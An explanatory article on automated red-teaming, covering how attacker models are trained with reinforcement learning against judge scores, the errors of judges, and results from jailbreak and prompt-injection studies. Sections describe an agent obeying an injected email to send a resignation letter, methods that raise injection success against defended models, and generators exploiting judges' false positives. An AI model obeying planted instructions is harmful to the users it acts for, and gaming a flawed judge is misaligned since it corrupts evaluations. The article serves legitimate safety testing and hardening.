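# Learned judges as reward signals for automated red-teaming and adversarial test generation

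## How one model is trained to test another

In automated red-teaming, one AI model writes tests for another AI system. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) defines red teaming more broadly as a structured search, by people or by AI, for the risks of a new system. People did most of the early work by hand, but hand-written tests are expensive and limited to what the testers think of. A model can write half a million tests, and a developer can then train it so that a growing share of them succeed.

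Most of the systems involved are language models. A language model takes some text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). It writes by drawing one token at a time from those probabilities. Training changes the probabilities by adjusting the model's parameters, the numerical weights inside it.

The training loop has three components. The generator writes an input, such as a question or an email. The target, which is the model or system under test, answers it. The judge reads the answer, usually with the input, and decides whether the target failed. A training procedure turns that verdict into a number, the reward, and adjusts the generator's weights to make inputs like the high-scoring ones more probable. This is reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring what it tries. In reinforcement learning terms, the generator is a policy, a rule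 that assigns a probability to each possible next action, which here is the next token.

Suppose the target is a recipe assistant whose owner has told it never to suggest a dish containing nuts. The generator writes a hundred requests, and nearly all of them get nut-free recipes. One request asks for something sweet to follow a Greek dinner, and the assistant suggests baklava. The judge marks this as a failure, so the generator gets a high reward for that request. Its next hundred requests include more for regional desserts, without anyone needing to know beforehand that these were a weak spot.

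The judge in this example could be a few lines of code that search the reply for the names of nuts and of dishes that contain them. Many failures can't be detected this way. Whether a reply is insulting or gives bad medical advice depends on its meaning, so detecting these failures requires a learned judge. This may be a classifier, a model trained to sort its inputs into categories, usually with a probability for each. It may also be a general-purpose language model that follows written grading instructions.

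### Real failures and judged failures

The tester wants inputs that make the target fail, but training uses only the judge's score. Let f(x, y) be 1 if the target's answer y to the test x is a real failure and 0 if it is not, and let r(x, y) be the score the judge assigns. Training raises the average of r over the generator's tests, which raises the average of f only to the extent that the judge is right. The generator gets the same reward for a test that misleads the judge into reporting a failure as for a test that makes the target fail.

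If a user asks for baklava and the assistant correctly declines because baklava contains walnuts, the word-searching judge finds "walnuts" in the reply and records a failure. This is a false positive, a test that the judge counts as a success although the target did not fail in the intended way. A generator that learns to ask for nut dishes by name could earn full reward from an assistant that never broke its rule.

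Precision is the share of the judge's reported successes that are real, and it can be poor even when the judge is nearly always right. Suppose the target fails on 20 tests out of 1,000, and the judge catches all 20 but also flags 2% of the 980 harmless answers. The judge is right 98% of the time, but it reports about 20 false alarms along with the 20 real failures, so its precision is about one half. A rising reward during training doesn't show whether precision is improving, because the generator can increase the reward either by finding more real failures, which raises precision, or by learning what kind of text the judge misreads, which lowers it. When the judge misses a real failure, the generator gets no reward for it and so isn't trained to find more like it.

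The main metric in this field is usually the attack success rate (ASR), the share of tests or goals that the judge counts as successful. Any errors the judge makes therefore carry over into the ASR.

### The 2022 experiment with Gopher

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) reports the founding experiment, run at DeepMind. Its models are long out of date, but current work still follows its design. The target was a chatbot made by giving Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, a hand-written text prefix that made it converse. Gopher was also the generator. The team used the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset, in which paid people try to provoke chatbots, to train a 1.4-billion-parameter version of Gopher as a judge of offensive utterances. The judge gave each reply a probability r of being offensive, and a reply counted as offensive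 if r was at least 0.5.

The team compared four ways of generating opening questions for a conversation. In the zero-shot method, the generator had no training for the task and continued a list introduced as questions to ask someone. Of half a million distinct questions generated this way, 18,444 (3.7%) drew offensive replies. The few-shot method added five of the zero-shot questions to the prompt as examples, choosing them with probability proportional to e^(r/T). T was 0.1, so a question with r near 1 was about 22,000 times as likely to be picked as one with r near 0. For the supervised method, the team trained the generator for one pass over the zero-shot questions that had drawn offensive replies.

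The fourth method was reinforcement learning, which began from the supervised generator and used the reward

−log(1 − r).

With natural logarithms this gives about 0.7 when r is 0.5, 2.3 at 0.9 and 4.6 at 0.99. Moving the judge from 90% to 99% confidence raises the reward as much as moving it from zero to 90%, so the generator has a strong incentive to keep refining a question that already works. Any output without a question mark received −3, lower than the worst score a proper question could get. The team also added a KL penalty, which grows as the generator drifts from its starting distribution, to keep it from settling on a single high-scoring question. A weight α, set to 0.4, 0.35 or 0.3, determined how much this penalty counted against the reward.

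The results below include human-written questions from the dialogue dataset for comparison. The last column is the percentage of three-word sequences in the questions that are unique, a rough measure of variety.

| Source of questions | Replies judged offensive | Questions judged offensive | Unique three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3.7% | 2.3% | 70.5% |
| Few-shot | 7.7% | 7.1% | 66.8% |
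| Supervised | 8.7% | 9.0% | 61.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.4 | 13.9% | 13.5% | 60.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.35 | 27.7% | 19.5% | 33.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.3 | 42.3% | 18.9% | 23.3% |
| Human adversaries | 11.7% | 35.6% | 69.1% |

With the strongest KL penalty, the trained generator was about as effective as the paid humans at drawing offensive replies. Its questions were somewhat less varied, and far fewer of them were offensive in themselves. With the weakest penalty, it drew offensive replies more than eleven times as often as the untrained generator, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible". Asking what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it tended to draw an offensive reply, so the generator learned to ask this repeatedly.

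That weakness seems real, since the chatbot talked about spying on people when asked to imagine being invisible. But the 42.3% figure largely counts this one weakness thousands of times, so it is a poor measure of how broadly the chatbot misbehaved. The zero-shot questions were in some ways more informative. When the team sorted the successful ones into 100 clusters, they found several distinct kinds of failure, including going along with a question's dubious premise and answering vulgarly when asked about embarrassing moments. One offensive joke that the chatbot often repeated appeared 546 times in its training data.

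The same narrowing occurred with a smaller model. *No Offense Taken* (Srivastava, Ahuja and Mukku, 2023) repeated the experiment with GPT-2 Large (about 770 million parameters) as the generator and the public chatbot BlenderBot as the target. The share of offensive replies rose from 1.67% for zero-shot questions to 68.91% for the best generator trained with reinforcement learning, and 83% of the lines that generator wrote contained the same sexual word. It had started from a model trained on few-shot questions, which already used such words heavily. A second generator, which started from zero-shot questions, reached only 4.15%. Reinforcement learning seems to have amplified an existing bias. Later researchers have tried to counter this by rewarding variety.

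In the Gopher experiment, the same classifier supplied the reward and counted the offensive replies, so 42.3% is the share of replies it flagged after the generator was trained to elicit replies it would flag. The classifier was right 84.5% of the time on the human-provoked conversations in its dataset. It must have wrongly flagged harmless replies to the zero-shot questions less often than that accuracy suggests, because it flagged only 3.7% of all the chatbot's replies to them and so cannot have misjudged much more than 3.7% of the harmless ones. But this percentage doesn't show how many of the 18,444 flagged replies were actually offensive.

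Perez and colleagues caught one error in the classifier, which was judging text partly by its position in the conversation. It marked the generator's questions as offensive 3.5 times as often as the chatbot's replies. In the training conversations, a human provocateur always spoke first and so took every odd-numbered turn, and the classifier had learned to associate those turns with offensive language. When the team put "Hello" before each question, which moved the question to an even-numbered turn, the share of questions judged offensive fell by a factor of 3.5.

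They advised testers to use a classifier that produces many false positives only to surface candidates, which other classifiers or human annotators then confirm. They considered missed failures worse than false positives. Lowering the threshold for calling a reply offensive catches some of these failures but produces more false positives.

The problem remains when a mechanical judge replaces the learned one. In another test, the team searched the chatbot's replies for strings in the format of a US Social Security number and found 825 different ones. Only 32 of these occurred in the chatbot's training data, of which 31 appeared to be fake and one was potentially real. The search correctly detected strings in that format, but the worry was that the chatbot might leak a real Social Security number.

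### Who runs such loops in 2025 and 2026

The targets have changed since 2022, when chatbots could only produce text. Many current systems are agents, models that read email, browse the web or run code on a user's behalf. Their characteristic weakness is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants an instruction in material the model reads to divert it from the user's task. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attack on the company's browser agent that was found by an attacker model OpenAI had trained. The attacker placed an email containing the instruction in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email, followed the instruction and sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive.

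Tests of this sort need a threat model, which states what the attacker may change and what counts as success. Without one, an attacker could rewrite the user's own request and count a success that no outsider could repeat. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, gives an example. The attacker can plant text in data that the agent may retrieve, but cannot control the user's request and does not know in advance the private information it is after. An attack succeeds only if the agent issues a particular function call, in the correct format, with the private information inside. A simple rule can check for that call, so the judge does not need to interpret meaning.

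Other work still uses learned judges. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* describes a generator built on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The generator receives one of three reward values, depending on how a language model judges the target's answer. The judge follows a rubric that another language model has written for the specific goal, so the same generator can learn to pursue many different goals. *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (2026) uses language-model judges for policy violations and, for tests of excessive refusal, a simple check of whether the system refused.

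Companies use such attackers in two ways. One is to evaluate models before release. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, which reports the model's test results, includes attacks by Shade, a tool from the security company Gray Swan that relies partly on reinforcement learning. Shade made 200 attempts at prompt injection in each of 40 coding scenarios. Without extra safeguards, 9.26% of the attempts succeeded, and at least one attempt succeeded in 31 of the 40 scenarios. Both figures are attack success rates, so a report always has to state whether it is counting attempts or scenarios. The choice also affects comparisons between models. Claude Opus 5's rate by attempts was 2.68%, less than a third of Fable 5.1's, but attacks still succeeded in 27 scenarios.

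The same results also show how much an ASR depends on which model answers and how strong the attacker is. A safety filter for cyber topics had diverted most requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and no attack succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The 9.26% is therefore the rate for the whole system, including the fallback model. When Gray Swan trained a stronger attacker, for longer and on more varied attacks, the rate on the same 40 scenarios rose to 56.87% against the same target.

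The other use is hardening, in which the developer trains the target on attacks that worked. Shi and colleagues used the results of their automated attacks to improve Gemini 2.5. OpenAI trained a new version of the Atlas agent against its attacker and gave it to all users, and *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) reports doing the same for GPT-5.6 at a far larger scale. A false positive is more harmful in hardening than in evaluation because it becomes a training example, and the target learns to avoid something that was never wrong. In evaluation, it only makes the result less accurate.

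## Learning from a score that has no gradient

Neural networks usually learn by backpropagation. The training program starts from a final score and works backwards through the calculation that produced it, finding how much the score would change if each weight changed slightly. These rates of change form the gradient, and training moves the weights slightly in the direction it gives. This works only if every step of the calculation responds smoothly to small changes in the step before it, and several steps between the generator's weights and the judge's verdict do not respond smoothly.

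The gradient first breaks in the generator, which draws each token at random. If the probability of the word "dessert" rises from 0.30 to 0.31, the draw usually gives the same word as before and occasionally a completely different one, but never a slightly different one. The target draws its answer in the same way. It may also be available only through a text interface, so the tester cannot backpropagate through its weights. If the target is an agent, it may send an email or run a program, and neither action has a derivative. A yes-or-no judge adds another break, because it gives 0 both to a flat refusal and to an answer that was almost a failure.

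Policy-gradient methods avoid all of these breaks by never differentiating the score. They use the score only to weight the gradient of the log-probability that the generator assigns to its own text.

### Deriving the policy gradient

Let π(x) be the probability that a generator with weights θ writes the test x for some goal, and let T(y | x) be the probability that the target answers it with y. The expected reward is the sum, over all possible tests and answers, of

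J(θ) = Σ π(x) T(y | x) r(x, y).

Only π depends on the generator's weights. Writing ∇ for the gradient with respect to θ, we get

∇J = Σ ∇π(x) T(y | x) r(x, y).

Nobody can compute this sum directly, because it runs over every possible text. Sampling doesn't help yet either, since ∇π(x) is not a probability and the sum is therefore not an average over tests that the generator writes. The log-derivative identity solves this. The derivative of log π is ∇π/π, so

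∇π(x) = π(x) ∇log π(x),

and substituting this into the sum gives

∇J = Σ π(x) T(y | x) r(x, y) ∇log π(x) = E[ r(x, y) ∇log π(x) ].

E stands for the average over the tests the generator writes and the answers the target gives. The tester can estimate this average by having the generator write a batch of tests, sending them to the target, collecting the judge's scores and averaging r ∇log π(x) over the batch. The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so log π(x) is a sum with one term per token. Ordinary backpropagation through the generator alone gives the gradient of each term. Ronald Williams published this method in 1992 under the name REINFORCE. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) carries out the same steps for interactions with many turns, where the terms describing how the environment reacts also drop out because they don't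 depend on θ.

A small example shows that the formula works. Suppose the generator has a single weight and can ask the recipe assistant only for a dessert, with probability p, or a soup. Dessert requests always score 1 and soup requests always score 0, so the expected reward is p. If p depends on the weight through the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns a number into a probability, the exact gradient is p(1 − p), which is 0.09 when p is 0.1. In the sampled version, one draw in ten on average is a dessert request, with a score of 1 and a log-probability gradient of 1 − p, or 0.9. The other draws score 0 and contribute nothing, so the average is also 0.09, calculated without any information about why the assistant fails on desserts.

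A single score for a whole text doesn't identify which words mattered. In the estimator for language models given in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), that score multiplies the gradient of every token in the text. If a request for a Greek dessert succeeds, training makes "please" more probable along with "Greek", and only many more samples can separate their effects. The problem is worse for attacks that run over several turns, for which *Automatic LLM Red Teaming* (Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham, 2025) uses a token-level reward.

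### Baselines, penalties and clipping

The estimate is noisy. If every test in a batch scores between 0.8 and 0.9, the formula pushes up the probability of all of them, and which tests gain most depends largely on which ones the generator happened to draw. Subtracting a baseline b from every score reduces this noise without changing the average, because

Σ π(x) b ∇log π(x) = b Σ ∇π(x) = b ∇(Σ π(x)) = b ∇1 = 0.

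The probabilities always add up to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero. The difference r − b is the advantage. If b is close to the average score, tests that did better than usual become more probable and tests that did worse become less probable.

The KL penalty deals with a different problem, which is that a generator trained on reward alone can drift into text that no longer resembles language, or into whatever the judge misreads. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives errors in the learned reward as the reason for including the penalty. The new objective is

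E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π_ref is the generator's starting distribution and KL is the average of log π(x) − log π_ref(x) over the tests that the current generator writes. The coefficient β sets the price of drifting.

This objective has an exact optimum, which *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) derives. The best possible generator gives each test a probability proportional to

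π_ref(x) · exp(r(x)/β),

where r(x) is the test's average score. So a test that scores 1 gains on a test that scores 0 by a factor of e^(1/β). That factor is about 2.7 when β is 1 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1. Real training rarely reaches the optimum, but the formula explains a good deal of what happens on the way. A small β concentrates the generator on its top-scoring tests, as the weakest penalty did in the Gopher experiment. A test that the starting model would almost never write can remain rare even with a perfect score. And the exponential factor is the same whether a high score is right or wrong, so the penalty limits how far judge errors can pull the generator but doesn't filter them out.

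In *RedRFT*, a benchmark of reinforcement-learning methods for red-teaming, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) varied the components of training. They found that the KL penalty was essential and that large batches made training more stable.

Their benchmark uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). Every test requires a call to the target and usually another to the judge, so it is wasteful to discard a batch after one small update. But the policy gradient is only correct for samples from the current generator. After a few updates the batch is out of date, and further steps on it can change the generator far too much.

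PPO limits this by comparing the new probability of each token with its probability when the generator wrote the batch. Call the ratio ρ and the advantage A. PPO maximizes the average of

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A ),

where clip holds ρ between the two limits. With ε at 0.2, a token with a positive advantage brings no further gain once it is 1.2 times as probable as before, and a token with a negative advantage brings no further gain once its probability has fallen to 0.8 of the old value. The minimum makes the limit one-sided. If an update has moved a token in the wrong direction, the full incentive to correct it remains.

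Schulman and colleagues tested this on seven simulated robotics tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result on each task scores 1. Reusing batches with no limit on each update averaged −0.39, and clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82. A KL penalty in place of clipping reached 0.74 at best. That penalty measured distance from the previous version of the policy, whereas the one used in red-teaming usually measures distance from the starting model. Many systems therefore use both, clipping to limit each update and the KL penalty to limit total drift.

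### Comparing tests within a group

PPO normally gets its baseline from a critic, a second network that learns to predict the expected reward. The critic is typically as large as the model it serves, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics problems, does without one. The generator writes several tests for the same goal, and the group's own average serves as the baseline. The advantage of test i is

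A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

The standard version keeps PPO's clipping and the KL penalty.

Suppose the goal is to get the recipe assistant to suggest a dish containing nuts, and the generator writes four requests. The judge scores them 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, so the mean is 0.3. The squared deviations are 0.36, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.04, which average 0.12, so the standard deviation is about 0.35.

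| Request | Judge's score | Score minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something sweet after a Greek dinner | 0.9 | +0.6 | +1.73 |
| A quick pasta for two | 0.1 | −0.2 | −0.58 |
| A soup for a cold day | 0.1 | −0.2 | −0.58 |
| A packed lunch for a child | 0.1 | −0.2 | −0.58 |

The update makes the Greek dessert request more probable with a weight of 1.73 and each of the others less probable with a weight of 0.58.

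Suppose the 0.9 was a false positive, because the assistant had declined to suggest baklava and the judge reacted to the word "walnuts". The four scores are still 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, so the mean, the advantages and the update do not change.

If all four scores are equal, whether at 0.1 or 0.9, every deviation from the mean is zero. Every advantage is then zero too, and the generator learns nothing from the scores. (The standard deviation is also zero, so programs add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) Only the KL penalty still acts on such a group, pulling the generator back towards its starting point.

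Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale of the scores. Four tests that score 0.13, 0.11, 0.11 and 0.11 also get advantages of +1.73 and −0.58, although a gap of 0.02 may be only noise in the judge. The setup in *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* reduces this effect by adding 0.1 to every standard deviation. The original four tests then get +1.34 and −0.45, while the nearly equal ones get +0.14 and −0.05. The setup also discards any group whose standard deviation is below 0.001. Each round uses four goals with 12 tests per goal and makes a single pass over the batch, so it doesn't need PPO's ratio or clipping. *OR Else* (2026) points out that the way the standard deviation is computed also matters. Dividing the squared deviations by three instead of four, as statisticians do for samples, turns +1.73 into +1.5.

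### When nearly every test fails

Against a robust target, groups with equal scores become the normal case. Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, give the probability that a group is informative, meaning that it contains at least one success and one failure under a yes-or-no reward. If each test succeeds with probability s and the group has K tests, this probability is

1 − (1 − s)^K − s^K.

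With 12 tests per group, about 72% of groups are informative when one test in ten succeeds. The share falls to 11% when one in a hundred succeeds and to 1.2% when one in a thousand does. The tester still runs every query in the other groups but learns almost nothing from them.

Rewards often include terms besides the judge's score, such as one for variety. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Auto-RT* that when the judge's score stays at zero, the generator can improve only these other terms, so it drifts away from looking for failures.

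One remedy is to have the judge give a graded score for how close the target came to failing. *ASTRA* (2025) uses such a score to separate near-misses from firm refusals. Suppose four tests score 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. A yes-or-no judge with a threshold of 0.5 would give them all 0, so the group would provide no training signal, but the graded scores give the near-miss an advantage of +1.73. Graded scores can guide training without loosening the definition of success. For example, the *Reward Integrity* system trains on a graded compliance score but counts a test as a break only when compliance falls below 0.25.

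Graded scores don't always help. In *A Systematic Investigation of RL-Jailbreaking in LLMs*, Mohammedalamen, Roice and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to choose how a helper model should rewrite prompts, and compared two rewards. The graded reward was the similarity between the target's answer and a reference answer, and the yes-or-no reward was whether that similarity exceeded 0.7. The graded reward did slightly better on two Llama models (36.8% against 32.4% of prompts, and 35.2% against 31.4%), but much worse on Qwen3-4B (46.4% against 63.1%) and also worse on Tiny-aya (49.4% against 59.2%).

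Their explanation is that graded rewards help against targets that refuse more often but can mislead against easier ones, where similarity is a poor proxy for success. The untrained baselines only loosely fit this explanation, since unmodified prompts succeeded less often on Qwen3-4B than on the larger Llama model. The confidence intervals for the two rewards also overlap on both Llama models. Better evidence comes from targets with safety filters, where the graded reward did better in every combination the team tried.

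Some failures are all or nothing, such as a prompt injection that must produce a particular tool call with the correct recipient. *Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) therefore used GPT-4o-mini to compare each new test with the best one so far, and added to the reward the model's estimated probability that the new one was better. The weight of this term was adjusted during training so that it would not outweigh real successes once these appeared. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks with planted instructions, the method succeeded in 58.00% of cases against Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 23.60% for the best hand-written template. However, the method could use up to 260 queries on each case, whereas a template is one fixed text. The comparison is also based on the goal, the context and the two texts, so while every test fails, the generator is learning from another model's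 guess about what might work.

**Staged credit.** If a system has a filter in front of the model, a test must pass the filter to affect the model. A judge that gives 0 to both blocked requests and model refusals hides any progress in getting past the filter. The *Reward Integrity* system can give an intermediate score to a test that passes the filter and gets a response. This is a reasonable training signal, but the intermediate score shows only that the test passed the filter.

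**Weakened targets.** Liu and colleagues created an intermediate stage by fine-tuning a copy of the target on harmful examples until it was less safe. They sent every test to both models and scored it 0 if the copy gave a safe answer, 1 if only the copy failed and 2 if the target failed as well. The scheme relies on the copy failing wherever the target fails, and in their experiments the target was safe in most cases where the copy was safe.

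The copy should be weak enough to fail noticeably more often than the target, but not so damaged that its failures have little to do with the target. Liu and colleagues made a series of progressively weaker copies and sent the same tests to all of them. Normally, if one copy fails a test, the weaker ones fail it too. For each test, they looked for the first copy that broke this pattern by failing where some weaker copy answered safely. A copy's First Inverse Rate is the share of tests on which it is the first to break the pattern. They used the last copy before this rate rose sharply, and it gave the best results on the six targets where they tried the alternatives.

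Auto-RT's second component saves queries by checking whether a test is sufficiently new and still matches its goal before sending it to the target. If the test fails either check, the component penalizes it immediately instead of sending it. The figures below are average attack success rates over the 100 best strategies each method found, on goals it had not trained on, with Llama Guard 2 as the judge.

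| Target | Plain reinforcement learning | With early checks | With weakened copy | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 6.15% | 7.38% | 25.30% | 48.15% |
| Vicuna 13B | 17.80% | 22.92% | 35.20% | 55.35% |
| Llama 2 13B | 2.05% | 2.46% | 6.80% | 11.00% |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.55% | 15.00% | 14.60% | 15.00% |

The gain is large on some targets and close to zero on Llama 3 8B. In theory, adding a reward for breaking the copy can also change which generator is optimal, because a generator that reliably breaks the copy but never the target still earns 1 point per test. Fine-tuning a copy also requires the target's weights, so for two larger models that they treated as closed, Liu and colleagues instead weakened the target with examples in its prompt. This raised success from about 5% to between 14% and 15%.

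*Jailbreak-R1* (2025) trains the generator against three weakened copies in turn, from weakest to strongest. A test that fails against the current copy receives no reward.

**Entropy and advantage weighting.** When the tester can only send queries, the remaining option is to make better use of the few successes. *PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) studied GRPO on models defended against prompt injection and found two problems. First, the generator fixed on the wording of the few tests that had worked, and its entropy collapsed. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, and when it is near zero, the generator writes almost the same test every time. Second, when tests did succeed, the failures around them dominated the update.

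The second problem is that failures carry as much total weight as successes, even though a failure only marks one wording as useless, while a success is an example of something that works. In the four-test example, the advantages add up to zero, so the three failures together carry as much weight as the one success.

PISmith drops the KL penalty and adds a bonus for entropy. The KL penalty is the generator's negative entropy plus a term that pulls the generator towards the starting model. Yin, Geng and colleagues argue that the entropy term in this penalty is not enough to prevent collapse. An unlimited bonus would reward random text, so theirs applies only when entropy is below a cap, for example 0.5. The bonus is largest when the average reward is near zero and shrinks to a base level as the average reward approaches a threshold τ.

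The other change multiplies the advantage of each successful test by

1 + (γ_max − 1)(τ − r̄)/τ,

where r̄ is the average reward. This applies as long as r̄ is below τ, and above it the multiplier is 1. With γ_max at 5, a success counts five times when almost everything fails and three times when the average reward is half the threshold.

The team trained a 4-billion-parameter generator on only 100 examples against Meta-SecAlign-8B, a model fine-tuned to resist prompt injection, and measured the average single-attempt success rate across 13 benchmarks. GPT-4o-mini was the judge. Plain GRPO reached 5%, advantage weighting alone 9%, the entropy bonus alone 57%, and the two together 87%. Most of the gain therefore comes from the exploration that the entropy bonus encourages, and advantage weighting helps little until there are successes to weight.

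**A sequence of targets.** If no test succeeds, training has no successes to reinforce. In *Climbing the Hill*, PISmith had a 0% success rate on AgentDyn, a benchmark of 560 prompt-injection cases, when it was trained directly against GPT-5.6-Luna or the more robust GPT-5.6-Terra. The same algorithm worked when the generator trained against easier targets first, but only if they were the right ones. The table gives the share of cases in which at least one of ten attempts succeeded.

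| Training sequence | Final target | Success within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna only | GPT-5.6-Luna | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, then GPT-5.6-Luna | GPT-5.6-Luna | 1.4% |
| GPT-5-nano, then GPT-5.6-Luna | GPT-5.6-Luna | 87.5% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra only | GPT-5.6-Terra | 0% |
| GPT-5-nano, then GPT-5.6-Terra | GPT-5.6-Terra | 1.6% |
| GPT-5-nano, GPT-5.6-Luna, then GPT-5.6-Terra | GPT-5.6-Terra | 45.0% |

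An intermediate target is useful only if training against it leaves the generator able to succeed at least occasionally against the next target. GPT-4o-mini was too easy to serve this purpose. To check this without training on the next target, Yin, Jin and colleagues freeze the generator after each stage and measure whether its success rate against that target is above zero.

These results also show that a low ASR can be misleading. GPT-5.6-Terra appeared perfectly secure against a generator that had received no training signal, but it failed in nearly half the cases against one that had. A failed training run is therefore weak evidence that a target is robust, unless the tester can show that the generator received a training signal. The final generator also succeeded within ten attempts in 47.3% of cases against GPT-6-Luna, which it had never trained on.

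### Alternatives to the policy gradient

Reinforcement learning is one of several ways to find tests that score well. Which one to use depends mainly on what the tester can access and whether the tester wants a few successful tests or a model that can keep writing them.

| Method | What the tester needs | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | The generator's weights, answers from the target and scores from the judge | A generator that can write tests for new goals |
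| Continuous relaxation of tokens | The weights of the target and the judge | Usually one short prompt per run |
| Gradient-guided token substitution | The weights of the target or of a similar open model | A string of tokens, often unreadable |
| Best-of-N and tree search | Answers and scores, with no training | Tests for one goal, with a new search for the next |
| Supervised training on past successes | The generator's weights and a stock of tests that worked | A generator that writes more tests of the same kind |

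Continuous relaxation replaces the discrete choice of each token with a continuous one, so that ordinary backpropagation can run from the judge to the prompt. *Gradient-Based Language Model Red Teaming* (Wichers, Denison and Beirami, 2024) did this with the Gumbel-softmax, a smooth approximation to drawing a token. Each position in the prompt holds a set of weights over the whole vocabulary, usually concentrated on one token, and the target receives a blend of tokens in those proportions. The target's answer is also a series of blends, which the judge scores. After training, the most probable token at each position is used in the actual prompt.

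The gradient shows how to change the prompt, which a score alone doesn't, but using it requires the weights of both models and a fixed length for prompts and answers. Wichers and colleagues trained with six prompt tokens and four answer tokens on a 2-billion-parameter version of Google's LaMDA. They then measured what share of 200 prompts were distinct and drew an unsafe answer. The share was 71% according to the classifier used in training, 33% according to a larger, separate classifier, and 12% when the larger classifier was given only the answer. Their reinforcement-learning baseline also scored 12% on this last measure. The training classifier had often flagged harmless answers because the prompt was unsafe, and following the gradient produced prompts that exploited this error. A variant that also rewarded natural-sounding prompts reached 62% on the answer-only measure. However, these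 results are for six-token prompts, which are far shorter than an email planted for an agent to read.

Gradient-guided substitution works with real tokens. It uses the gradient to estimate which replacement at each position would most improve the objective, swaps the token and repeats. The objective is often the probability that the target begins its reply agreeably. Chen and colleagues argue that this suits prompt injection poorly, since a more compliant tone doesn't produce the right tool call with the right parameters. The resulting strings tend to look unnatural, so they are poor evidence of what ordinary users might type. They can still matter for systems whose weights are secret. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) describes strings optimized on smaller open models that also worked on larger closed ones.

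Search methods don't update any model's weights. Best-of-N has a model write N tests and keeps the one with the highest score. Tree search has a model revise its tests based on the target's replies, drops the weak branches and continues from the strong ones. The replies carry more information than a single number, so a search that uses them may need fewer queries to find its first success. In the PISmith comparison on Meta-SecAlign-8B, three search methods averaged between 11% and 21%, well above plain GRPO's 5% but far below PISmith's 87%. A search has to start again for every new goal, while the compute used to train a generator is spread over all the tests it later writes. According to Zheng and colleagues, gradient-free search also depends heavily on good hand-written starting prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of many tests also favors those that the judge has scored too high.

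With a yes-or-no reward and no baseline, the policy gradient in reinforcement learning is the sum of ∇log π(x) over the tests that succeeded, which is also the gradient for supervised training on those tests. After the first update, reinforcement learning draws new tests from the changed generator and scores them, whereas supervised training keeps reusing the same successful tests.

In Liu and colleagues' experiments, supervised training beat plain reinforcement learning on 11 of 16 targets, so fresh sampling does not guarantee better attacks when rewards are sparse. But supervised training produced much more similar strategies, with an average similarity of 0.82 to 0.94 depending on the target, compared with 0.50 to 0.64 for reinforcement learning. Part of that gap is due to a penalty for repetition in the reinforcement-learning runs. When the team defended Vicuna 7B against the strategies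 from a first round and attacked it again, the success rate of supervised training fell from 36.90% to 5.24%, while that of plain reinforcement learning fell from 31.95% to 20.10%.

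## Turning a judge's verdict into a reward

All of these methods, whether they train a generator or search for single tests, need a score. Four kinds of judge commonly supply it.

| Judge | What it reads | What it returns | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier | The reply, often with the test | A probability for each category of failure | Many labeled examples in advance, then little per verdict |
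| Language model with a rubric | The reply and a list of grading questions | Answers or ratings | A model call per verdict, but no labeled examples |
| Rule written for one goal | The reply and one question about that goal | The probability of a "yes" | A model call per verdict and a new rule for every goal |
| Program | Recorded actions, or the output of running code | Usually 0 or 1 | Writing the check, then little per verdict unless it has to run code |

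A classifier is fast enough to score every test in a large training run, but it recognizes only the kinds of failure in its training data. Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, expect content-safety classifiers to do poorly on malware and data leaks, because most safety datasets contain few examples of them. A broad classifier also lets the generator earn full reward from whichever failure is easiest to elicit. If one score covers profanity, threats and bad medical advice, for example, the generator might elicit only profanity.

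With a language model as judge, the tester can cover a new kind of failure by writing new questions. For the recipe assistant, these might be "Does the reply recommend a dish?" and "Does that dish contain nuts?" A reply that declines to suggest baklava gets a "no" to the first question, so it is no longer flagged by mistake, as it was by the word search. However, a language model may apply the same question inconsistently across replies.

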